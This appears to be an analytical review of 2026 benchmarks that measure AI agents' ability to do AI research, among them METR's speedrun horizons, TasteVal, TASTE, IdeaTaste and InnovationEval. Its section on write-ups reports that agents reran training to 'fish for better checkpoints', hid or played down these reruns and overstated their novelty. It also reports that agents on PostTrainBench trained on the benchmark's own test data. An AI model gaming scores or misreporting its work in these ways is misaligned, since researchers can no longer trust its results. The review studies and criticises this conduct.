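The speedrun's maintainer reviewed ten changes by the two best models and would have merged seven, though he described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs." He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the program that feeds data to the GPUs, which the model had found by studying how long each training step took. He rejected one change that kept training past the planned end and stopped at the first check that reached the target loss, and another that froze part of the network when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. These two changes were tailored to this contest's target loss and would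 probably fail elsewhere.

The rejected changes included some of the larger gains, so the mergeable share of the speedup was about 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5, which leaves improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%. People could have produced these for about $2,250 and $1,250, so the horizons are at most those amounts if only mergeable work counts. METR doesn't apply this discount to its headline figures. The gap between passing a test and being acceptable also appears on SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

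### How far to trust the dollar figures

The human cost is the least reliable number in the calculation. If people need c dollars for each 1% improvement, the agent in the earlier example has a horizon of (0.02c)² dollars, so doubling the human cost quadruples the horizon. METR recalculated the horizons of its two best agents with cheaper and more expensive human labour. Dividing each horizon by the human cost of a 1% improvement gives the improvement where the curves cross.

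| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Gain at the horizon | GPT-5.5: horizon | Gain at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the ranking of models is fairly robust and that the gain should change less than the dollar amount. The gain barely changes between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents' curves are nearly flat, but between $1,000 and $2,500 it rises elevenfold for Opus 4.8, and the two models swap ranks. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more.

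The true human cost is probably above $2,500. METR left out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some records. It also left out general thinking and discussion, which one of the two contestants put at about 500 hours over a year, compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for all contestants over two years. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons. Leaving out the contestants' GPU spending matters less, since each of the two had used only $3,000 to $4,000 worth of GPU time for all their records.

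The agents' costs are uncertain too. METR considers its scaffold inefficient, because experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs and the agents launched many that they probably didn't need. It expects a cheaper scaffold to change the horizons little, which seems right for these runs. Opus 4.8's whole improvement of about 1.5% is worth $3,750 in human labour, so its horizon would have been $3,750 even if the agent had worked for free. The cost saving would have grown much more than the horizon. A better scaffold might also help the model find further improvements, which METR's argument doesn't cover.

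Choosing the starting code involves a compromise. In trial runs from record 12, set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 openly applied later records from memory. None of the models METR questioned knew of any record after number 78, so such contamination is unlikely in the main runs. But the starting code for those runs already contained work by agents, including Station's record, which shortens the horizon according to the apple-picking model.

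OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself, and neither has disclosed whether it did. The direction of the resulting error is unclear. METR warns in one place that such training would make the horizon misleadingly short, and in another that it would overstate what the agent can do on new problems.

All six models are now well behind the best ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and Fable 5 later kept improving for more than a week on Prime Intellect's version of the contest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The horizons of a few thousand dollars therefore describe models from the first half of 2026 at best, and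 current models would probably do better.

### People working with agents

Most researchers neither work alone nor leave an agent unattended for five days. A person who uses an agent well should do at least as well as either could separately. METR sketched a third curve for this hybrid work but had no data for it. But an earlier METR experiment found that people could do worse with AI than without it.

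Experiments that give AI to some people and withhold it from others have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to measure software developers' productivity this way, 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the results were missing the tasks on which AI helps most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving AI to everyone. Participants had eight hours to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot shows that a newer model can make people considerably faster on an engineering task with a clear score. But no group worked without AI, so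 the comparison between the hybrid curve and the human one is still missing.

### If the curves stopped crossing

An agent has an expenditure horizon only if its returns fall off faster than people's. If an agent gained 1% for every $1,000, no matter how much it had already gained, then at every budget it would beat people who need $2,500 per 1%. It would have no horizon, and testers would have to report its cost per 1% instead.

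In the apple-picking model, this happens when λ reaches 1 and no apple is out of the agent's reach. If the agent is much faster per dollar than people, its horizon before then is about

ln(1 / (1 − λ)) / r_H dollars.

Raising λ from 50% to 90% makes the horizon 3.3 times as long, but raising it from 90% to 99% only doubles it. At 100% the horizon is infinite. Slow growth in the horizon would therefore be poor evidence that agents are far from matching people. In a real test, the curves might fail to cross only because the money ran out first, which is harder to rule out when horizons are longer.

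METR notes that if agents stayed ahead of people at every budget across all of frontier AI research, they would have automated it by many of the definitions AI companies use. Agents could begin to speed up their own development before then. In the basic apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old pace. Cunningham and Shetty also consider a version in which picked apples make the next agent taller. In this version, a small increase δ in an agent's reach exposes fδ new apples, where f is the density of apples at that height, and each apple adds β to the next agent's reach. The next increase is then βfδ, so the process sustains itself if βf is greater than 1. They offer this as a proof of concept and don't estimate β or f.

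One contest can't establish that agents have overtaken people in general. Checking a speedrun entry takes many training runs, but each lasts less than two minutes. By contrast, a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether some changes to the pre-training of the largest models work. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do worse on pre-training and better on prompts and scaffolds, where ideas are cheap to try. If research has no agreed metric, no curve can be plotted for either agents or people.

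## Testing the choice of experiments apart from the coding

An agent can fail at research because it chose a bad experiment or because it carried out a good one badly. On one ResearchGym task, for example, the agent had the right idea but couldn't make it work. A score for the whole run doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The difference matters for forecasts, because agents that code well but choose badly would mostly use up scarce GPU time faster.

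Researchers often call the ability to choose experiments well "research taste". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability by having one agent choose the experiments and another code them.

### A researcher who may not write code

The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between runs should come mainly from the Researcher. The Researcher can search the web, watch the training curves and cancel an experiment, but it can't run code or read the code that the Coder writes.

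Two monitoring models keep the roles separate. One rejects the Researcher's descriptions if they specify code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other rejects the Coder's reports if they suggest what to try next or reveal a score on the hidden test data. A run ends when its experiments have used the GPU for 40 hours, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Time the Researcher spends thinking counts only toward the 120-hour limit.

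Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from scratch and keep them private to prevent contamination. The tasks include choosing pre-training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against adversarial prompts. In one published example, which isn't among the eight, the Researcher has to assemble 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the average loss over the nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the rest, and which of these questions to use GPU time on first.

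For comparison, 24 experts from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia worked with the same Coder and budgets, at least two on each task. Each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. This baseline is a demanding standard because it compares a model's typical run with the best of several experts' attempts.

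### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = (GPU-hours the expert needs to reach score s) / (GPU-hours the model needs to reach s).

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so s is the final score of the worse run. If a model takes about 17 H100-hours to reach the score the best expert finished with after 40, its multiplier is 40/17, or about 2.3. A model that does worse than the expert has a multiplier below 1. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 3 H100-hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

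Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. Because a direct comparison with the experts stops being informative once a model is far above or below them, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the strongest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result into expert units. If the reference model is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, a model that needs half as much compute as the reference gets a multiplier of 2.6.

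Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, about one thirtieth of the experts' average of $9,123, which was mostly salary. Jaffe and Sherburn plot score against spending for four of the tasks. Opus 5.5 was ahead of the experts throughout the observed range on those four, so it has no measurable expenditure horizon on them.

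The performance multiplier ignores the time taken and compares final scores, with a deliberately weak submission at 0 and the expert baseline at 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
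| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The models reached these scores while working differently from the experts. The strongest experts measured the seed noise in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

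Splitting the work could have handicapped the models, since a researcher who never sees the code may miss what went wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 without the split and 0.84 with it, so the split made no detectable difference. But Opus 4.8 was already the Coder in the main experiment, and the split probably matters more for a model that codes much worse.

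### Two trends from the same runs

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn tried each model's release date as a possible turning point, and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December fitted best. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break.

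Both trends can be true because progress on a research problem slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's score rises like this:

| Expert's GPU-hours | Expert's score | Compute multiplier of a model that ends at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1 |

The compute multiplier doubles with each row, but the final score rises by 60%, then 15%, then 9%. If new models' final scores double every 14.6 months, the first step takes about 10 months, the second about 3 and the third less than 2. The compute multiplier therefore accelerates even though final scores grow at a constant rate. In the real data, the compute multiplier rose 8.2-fold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, while the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold.

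Some of the apparent break in December 2025 could therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the curve. Jaffe and Sherburn don't offer this explanation, but one of their checks is consistent with it. They recalculated everything as if the runs had stopped earlier, where the curves are steeper. With shorter budgets, the compute multiplier doubled more slowly and the performance multiplier doubled faster, in 10.5 months with a five-hour budget instead of 14.6.

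There is also evidence that progress sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This speedup is smaller than the nearly fivefold change in the compute multiplier. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against a general index of model capability instead of the date, most of the break remained. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. Faster general progress therefore explains only part of the break, and flattening curves may plausibly explain much of the rest.

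The lack of a detected break in final scores isn't strong evidence of steady progress either. The most likely break in that series falls on the same December date, and a test with eight tasks could easily miss a modest break.

### Which trend to use in a forecast

The compute multiplier suits forecasts in which GPU time for experiments is the bottleneck, because it can be treated as extra GPUs. Modeling whether AI research could speed itself up requires a number of this kind. The performance multiplier better predicts how good an agent's result will be on a project of fixed size. An eightfold rise in the compute multiplier does not imply anything close to an eightfold improvement in results.

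Each run used one GPU and did one experiment at a time, so even when used properly, a compute multiplier of 2 means only finishing in half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean that half the GPUs would do the same work in the same time, because researchers learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. The 3.0-month figure also applies only to these tasks with a 40-hour budget. A company whose experiments are on a steeper part of the curve should expect a slower rate.

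Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that partly depends on how fast taste improves. The probability that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, which assume that the 3-month trend continues in step with general capability and that the kinds of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast.

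The first assumption must eventually fail on tasks like these. Another year of doubling every 3.0 months would raise Opus 5.5's multiplier to about 37, and a model would then match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 65 minutes. Opus 5.5 proposes about 24 experiments in a run, or one for every 1.7 GPU-hours, so the future model would have to match the expert before a single experiment of that length finished.

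### Is this research taste?

Scientists usually use "taste" to mean choosing a good target as well as finding an efficient way to reach it. Kirgis and colleagues' objection to scored tests also applies to TasteVal, because the problem, metric and data are set before the Researcher starts.

The distinction between choosing experiments and choosing what to investigate seems to matter in practice. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also describe TasteVal's result as a doubling of AI's ability to "self-direct research". That description is too broad, because the Researcher directs its experiments but doesn't decide what to investigate.

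Jaffe and Sherburn concede most of this. They define taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and say that they measure only the "experimental" part, with the problem fixed. They warn that their forecasts are upper bounds if the other parts improve more slowly. Their narrower term is fair, because deciding which of twenty possible experiments deserves the next two GPU-hours takes judgement, and ordinary researchers spend a large part of their week on such decisions. But dropping "experimental" and calling it just "taste" would overstate what they measured.

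They also looked for originality. Claude Fable 5, with web access, sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe with different settings.
- *Composed* ones combine known components, each used much as published.
- *Modified* ones change the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* ones contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature.

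None of the agents' submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Most submissions from runs with a compute multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed. The experts invented nothing either; 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The tasks evidently reward skilled combination, for people as much as for models, so they are a poor test of invention.

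In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made four tasks less well defined by hiding the validation data and the scoring rule, and telling the model only that a hidden score existed. The compute multiplier of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts never faced the harder version. Still, a loss of about half is plausible, because a researcher without a metric has to put effort into building one. Opus 5 often built a substitute test set from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly.

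### Judging other people's proposals

Choosing a research direction partly means comparing proposals before anyone has run them. Some tests avoid uncertainty about the results by using finished work. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), for example, asks models to rate published papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used proposals for AI safety experiments whose outcomes nobody knew.

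Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

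Fable 5 picked it in 60% of cases, against an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Part of the failure comes from pairs that contain two answers to the same question. On these, the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although their instructions told them not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

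The human figure also needs careful interpretation. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements after discussion, and to 77% in the final set, which contains only clear preferences. The models had no one to discuss the proposals with. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about what would work and 21% from different priorities, but in 17% one researcher had misread the proposal. TASTE therefore measures agreement with a small group of people on the cases they found clearest, so a model with better judgement than theirs could score lower for disagreeing with them.

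Even so, Opus 5's compute multiplier on TasteVal is about eleven times that of Opus 4.5, while neither model is distinguishable from chance on TASTE. This is a reason to doubt the AI Futures calculation's assumption that all kinds of taste improve at the same rate, though a test with 92 pairs could easily miss a moderate improvement.

### Proposing ideas

Judging a proposal is still easier than coming up with the idea. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with the papers people published in those fields in 2026.

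A language model breaks each idea into parts, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan, and checks which parts have a match on the other side. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction p of human papers share a given part with another human paper, a match on that part has the weight

w = −log₂ p.

In machine-learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers share a problem with another 2026 paper, but only 4% share an approach. Rarer matches score higher, so a matching problem scores 1.8 and a matching approach scores 4.6. The 2026 papers match one another far from perfectly, so the human level is their average score against each other.

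The agents reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They found the problems and motivations of human papers much more often than the approaches. For example, one human paper reduced the overhead of moving parts of a model in and out of memory by retraining the component that chooses among them. An agent's proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added software to predict which parts it would need. Larger groups of agents did little to close the gap.

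Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers, without knowing their origin, to test whether proposals that resemble no published paper are good ideas that everyone missed. On a 100-point scale of expected success, the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. The proposals that resembled no published paper scored lowest, at 47, which suggests that most of them weren't overlooked good ideas.

However, similarity to human work is a doubtful measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from the reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched few, but the reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution. The reviewers' scores are better evidence of a gap than the 18%, although the human authors had an advantage because they had seen their ideas tried.

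None of the six models is among the leaders on TasteVal, and several are small or cheap versions, so IdeaTaste doesn't show how well the best current models choose ideas. Zhong and colleagues plan to continue the test by scoring new proposals against papers not yet written, which would also rule out contamination.

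## Rediscovering a method that people had just invented

IdeaTaste scored proposals that nobody had carried out. InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, also requires the agent to implement its idea and measure the improvement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two agents to invent a post-training method and compared the results with a human method published too recently for either model to have seen. The better agent achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count and 15% on a stricter one.

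### How a model can teach itself

The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026. It addresses a weakness in the usual reinforcement learning for language models. In the common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each answer i a reward r_i. Every token in that answer then gets the same credit, called the advantage:

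A_i = r_i − (average reward of the group).

If one of four programs passes its tests, every token in it gets an advantage of +0.75, and every token in the other three gets −0.25. A program that fails because of one wrong character is therefore penalized for its correct tokens too. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Many testing environments return more than a pass or a fail, such as an error message with the line that caused it. SDPO uses that text in four steps:

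1. The model, in the role of student, answers a question x with an answer y.
2. The environment returns feedback f, which can be an error message or a successful answer from the same group.
3. The same model, now with f in its prompt, acts as the teacher. It writes nothing new, but recalculates how probable each token of the old answer is.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

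The quantity that training reduces is

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)] ).

Here π_θ is the model's probabilities for the next token, and y_<t is the answer before position t. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. The stopgrad operator keeps training from adjusting the teacher's side. Otherwise, as *DemoPSD* (2026) also explains, the teacher's probabilities could drift towards the student's and stop reflecting the feedback.

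Hübotter and colleagues give a small example with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's range stops just before its second number, so the fix is to delete the "+ 1". The teacher isn't given a corrected program, but its predictions differ from the old answer at only a few tokens, where the mistake is.

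Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the n the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.90 and a closing bracket 0.08, while the teacher gives them 0.10 and 0.88. In SDPO, a token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. The plus sign's advantage is log(0.10/0.90), or −2.2, and the bracket's is log(0.88/0.08), or +2.4. Training therefore makes the bracket more likely in that position and leaves alone the tokens on which student and teacher agree.

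On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with a strengthened version of GRPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The teacher adds little to the running time, because recalculating probabilities for an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one.

The gains are less consistent on science questions and tool use, where the environment gives only a score and the teacher has to learn from successful answers. SDPO averaged 70.2% there and GRPO 66.6%. After five hours of training on chemistry, the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions. But SDPO scored lower than GRPO in three of the ten combinations of model and subject, including biology with both models.

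SDPO built on older methods. Researchers had already trained student models on their own answers with a stronger model as teacher, and had put error messages back into prompts to get corrected answers. Hübotter and colleagues saw that a model with feedback in its prompt could replace the stronger teacher. A model trained on text from before 2026 had probably been exposed to all the older methods, so asking it to rediscover SDPO, or find something as good, was not absurd.

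Other researchers soon built on the method. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), from April, sends correct answers to GRPO and failed ones to SDPO. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), from May, introduces a version that weights questions by how often the model gets them right. These follow-ups are decent evidence that SDPO was a real advance, though it evidently left room for improvement.

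### 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet

Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing baseline and told each to develop a novel post-training technique that would beat it. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Any method with a gain comparable to SDPO's would have counted as a success.

The precautions against contamination were stronger than in most tests. Both models' training data predated the paper, so they couldn't have learned SDPO in training, and a sandbox without internet access kept them from looking it up. The sandbox also blocks a kind of contamination that agents cause themselves. *ImportAI 449* reports that agents on PostTrainBench downloaded the benchmark's evaluation data and trained on it, and that some hardcoded its problems.

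Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $10,500 at the rental price in the Athanor campaign. That is almost twice what Fable 5 used in its eight days on the optimizer speedrun, but post-training experiments take a lot of compute. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions and tool use each took four GPUs for about six hours, or 24 GPU-hours. At that size, the budget covers 125 runs, while Fable 5 ran 811 experiments on the speedrun. With three seeds per candidate, an agent could have tried only about 40.

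### From 35% to 15%

The score compares the agent's improvement with SDPO's:

share of SDPO's gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

Of the two agents, only GPT-5.6 Sol improved the key metrics, apparently by copying methods it already knew. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar wall-clock times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, it achieved 15%. Some of the drop may come from excluding the gains that the agents got by rerunning their training, which broke the rules.

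Longer training can easily be mistaken for a better method. In the SDPO paper, GRPO's score with Olmo3 on chemistry rose from 39.7% after one hour to 56.7% after five. That 17-point gain is about three quarters the size of SDPO's 22.5-point lead over the better GRPO version. If methods are compared after the same number of steps, an agent's method that takes twice as long per step gets a similar advantage from the extra training time. Hübotter and colleagues also compare methods by wall-clock time, so this stricter comparison holds the agent to the same standard as the human researchers.

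The slow code is arguably an engineering fault that a good programmer might fix without changing the idea. So 35% is a reasonable ceiling for Sol's idea, while 15% better describes what Sol delivered. Neither share is large. They would be about 2.7 and 1.1 points of a 7.6-point gain, which is the size of SDPO's on LiveCodeBench.

Fable 5 achieved about 2%, according to Owen's full report, which has the same title as the summary. Owen and Bye say that the model's technique failed to improve performance, which seems the right way to read such a small number.

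The order of the two models is surprising, since Fable 5 did much better than Sol on the optimizer speedrun. Patience with small changes may help more on the speedrun than in post-training. The order may also be due to chance, since repeat runs of one model often differ too. A difference of 13 percentage points between two agents on one task is poor evidence of which is the better researcher.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol did that job from a fairly underspecified prompt. Sol still scored low on InnovationEval because the test measures whether a model can invent a better way to do post-training, not whether it can carry it out. Both results are compatible with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which places Sol and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

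### Write-ups that hid the weakness

Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models had recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

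Rerunning an experiment is normal if the researcher averages the results, but the agents kept only the best one. Readers could have corrected for that if the write-ups had given the number of attempts. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention them.

The field's scoring habits make this trick easy. For their own results on science questions and tool use, Hübotter and colleagues report the highest score that each method reached within one hour and within five. Reporting the highest score does little harm when both methods get the same training time and a similar number of runs, but it favors a method that gets many more runs than the other.

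The agents also oversold their originality. They described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had started from it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. This kind of misrepresentation is harder to catch than invented numbers, because every sentence can be accurate while the paper as a whole misleads.

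Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, meaning that the model pursued the score instead of the goal behind it, but they leave open whether it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. People oversell their methods too. Most of the Muon variant's advantage, for example, vanished after proper tuning. An untuned baseline can be an honest oversight, but that is harder to say of a rerun when the agent has just written that it is for fishing.

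Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which undercuts the value of using one. This is convincing for the claims of novelty but less so for the numbers. A script could launch ten new runs each of the agent's method and the baseline. At the SDPO paper's rate, these would use 480 GPU-hours, or 16% of the GPU-hours the agent had. Finding out which component produced a gain takes more runs, and somebody has to decide which components to remove.

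Checking whether the method is new is harder to automate. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, finds that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts from a language model. For now, this part of the review needs someone who knows the literature, which takes up expert time that an automated researcher is meant to save.

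### When the model already had the answer

Like ResearchGym's testers, Owen and Bye tried to separate a lack of ideas from poor execution, so they also tested models that didn't need to find the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and their newer training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of remembering its details. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text.

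| Model | Access to SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous count |
| Fable 5 | None | About 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training data | Highest score of all, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably from training data | Tried SDPO, gave it up, and stayed below the original |
| Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Still below the original |

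Astra didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it searched for "SDPO" in the starting code while building its method. Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memory. Without the transcript, a tester could have mistaken the result for an independent invention, which is the error that contamination causes. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments. It then presented another change as its main contribution, although that change added little to its score.

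None of these agents matched SDPO, even though they were given the idea. Owen and Bye infer that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected engineering to be easier to automate than idea generation. That may still be true, but here the engineering was hard enough to prevent the agents from succeeding.

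We can estimate the size of each bottleneck by comparing the same model with and without the paper. Suppose a model achieves 2% of the gain alone and 60% with the paper (the second number is invented). Then the paper removes 58 points of the shortfall, and the remaining 40 are due to execution. This split is rough because a paper supplies the idea but also makes execution easier, since it contains settings, warnings and a list of what to measure.

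Fable 5 is best for such a comparison because only the paper changes. Astra and Fable 5.1 are different models from the ones that worked without SDPO, so a better score could come from greater general ability.

The results for these two are also harder to interpret because the prompt asked for a novel technique. A model that remembers SDPO and takes this request literally has a reason not to submit a faithful copy, so its final score isn't a reliable measure of whether it could have implemented the method.

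A model's memory of a paper may also be too patchy to build from. SDPO has a simple formula, but Hübotter and colleagues needed two adjustments to make training stable: a teacher that changes more slowly than the student, and a symmetric measure of the distance between them. They also tuned the settings. A model that remembered the formula but not the adjustments might well see several bad experiments in a row, as Fable 5.1 did. This is only a guess about what went wrong, but a person might have failed in the same way. There is no comparison with a competent engineer who had the same paper and code but not the published program. If that engineer also fell short, part of what looks like weak execution by agents would be the ordinary difficulty of replicating a paper.

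### One success as the yardstick

InnovationEval's early results rest on one target method, one scaffold and a handful of runs. Another scaffold might have raised the scores, and both of the models that worked without SDPO now have successors. There are also too few runs to show that an agent is unlikely to find a method as good as SDPO. If an agent has some fixed chance of finding one with 3,000 GPU-hours, two failures rule out only a chance above 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance of 10% or more would take 29 failures in a row, which would use 87,000 GPU-hours and cost about $300,000.

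The runs missed by a wide margin, and 2% is not close to success, so they provide somewhat better evidence than a count of failures alone. But research pays off unevenly, so a few weak runs are little evidence of how often a good one would occur.

The choice of target makes the human level even harder to reach. The test needs a human method with a clear gain, since 15% of a tiny improvement would be impossible to measure, so the target is always an attempt that worked. In an invented example, 100 human projects try to beat the same baseline with the same resources. Of these, 70 achieve nothing, 20 achieve a fifth of SDPO's gain, nine achieve half of it, and one is SDPO. The average is 9.5% of SDPO's gain. Sol's 15% would beat that average and 70 of the 100 projects, but it would still score far below the human level on InnovationEval.

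The agents and the human researchers also had different resources. An agent's GPU time cost $10,500. SDPO has 11 authors, and at a salary cost of $150 an hour, that amount would pay each of them for a little over six hours, with nothing left for experiments. The agents' model calls cost extra, but the human project very likely still cost more.

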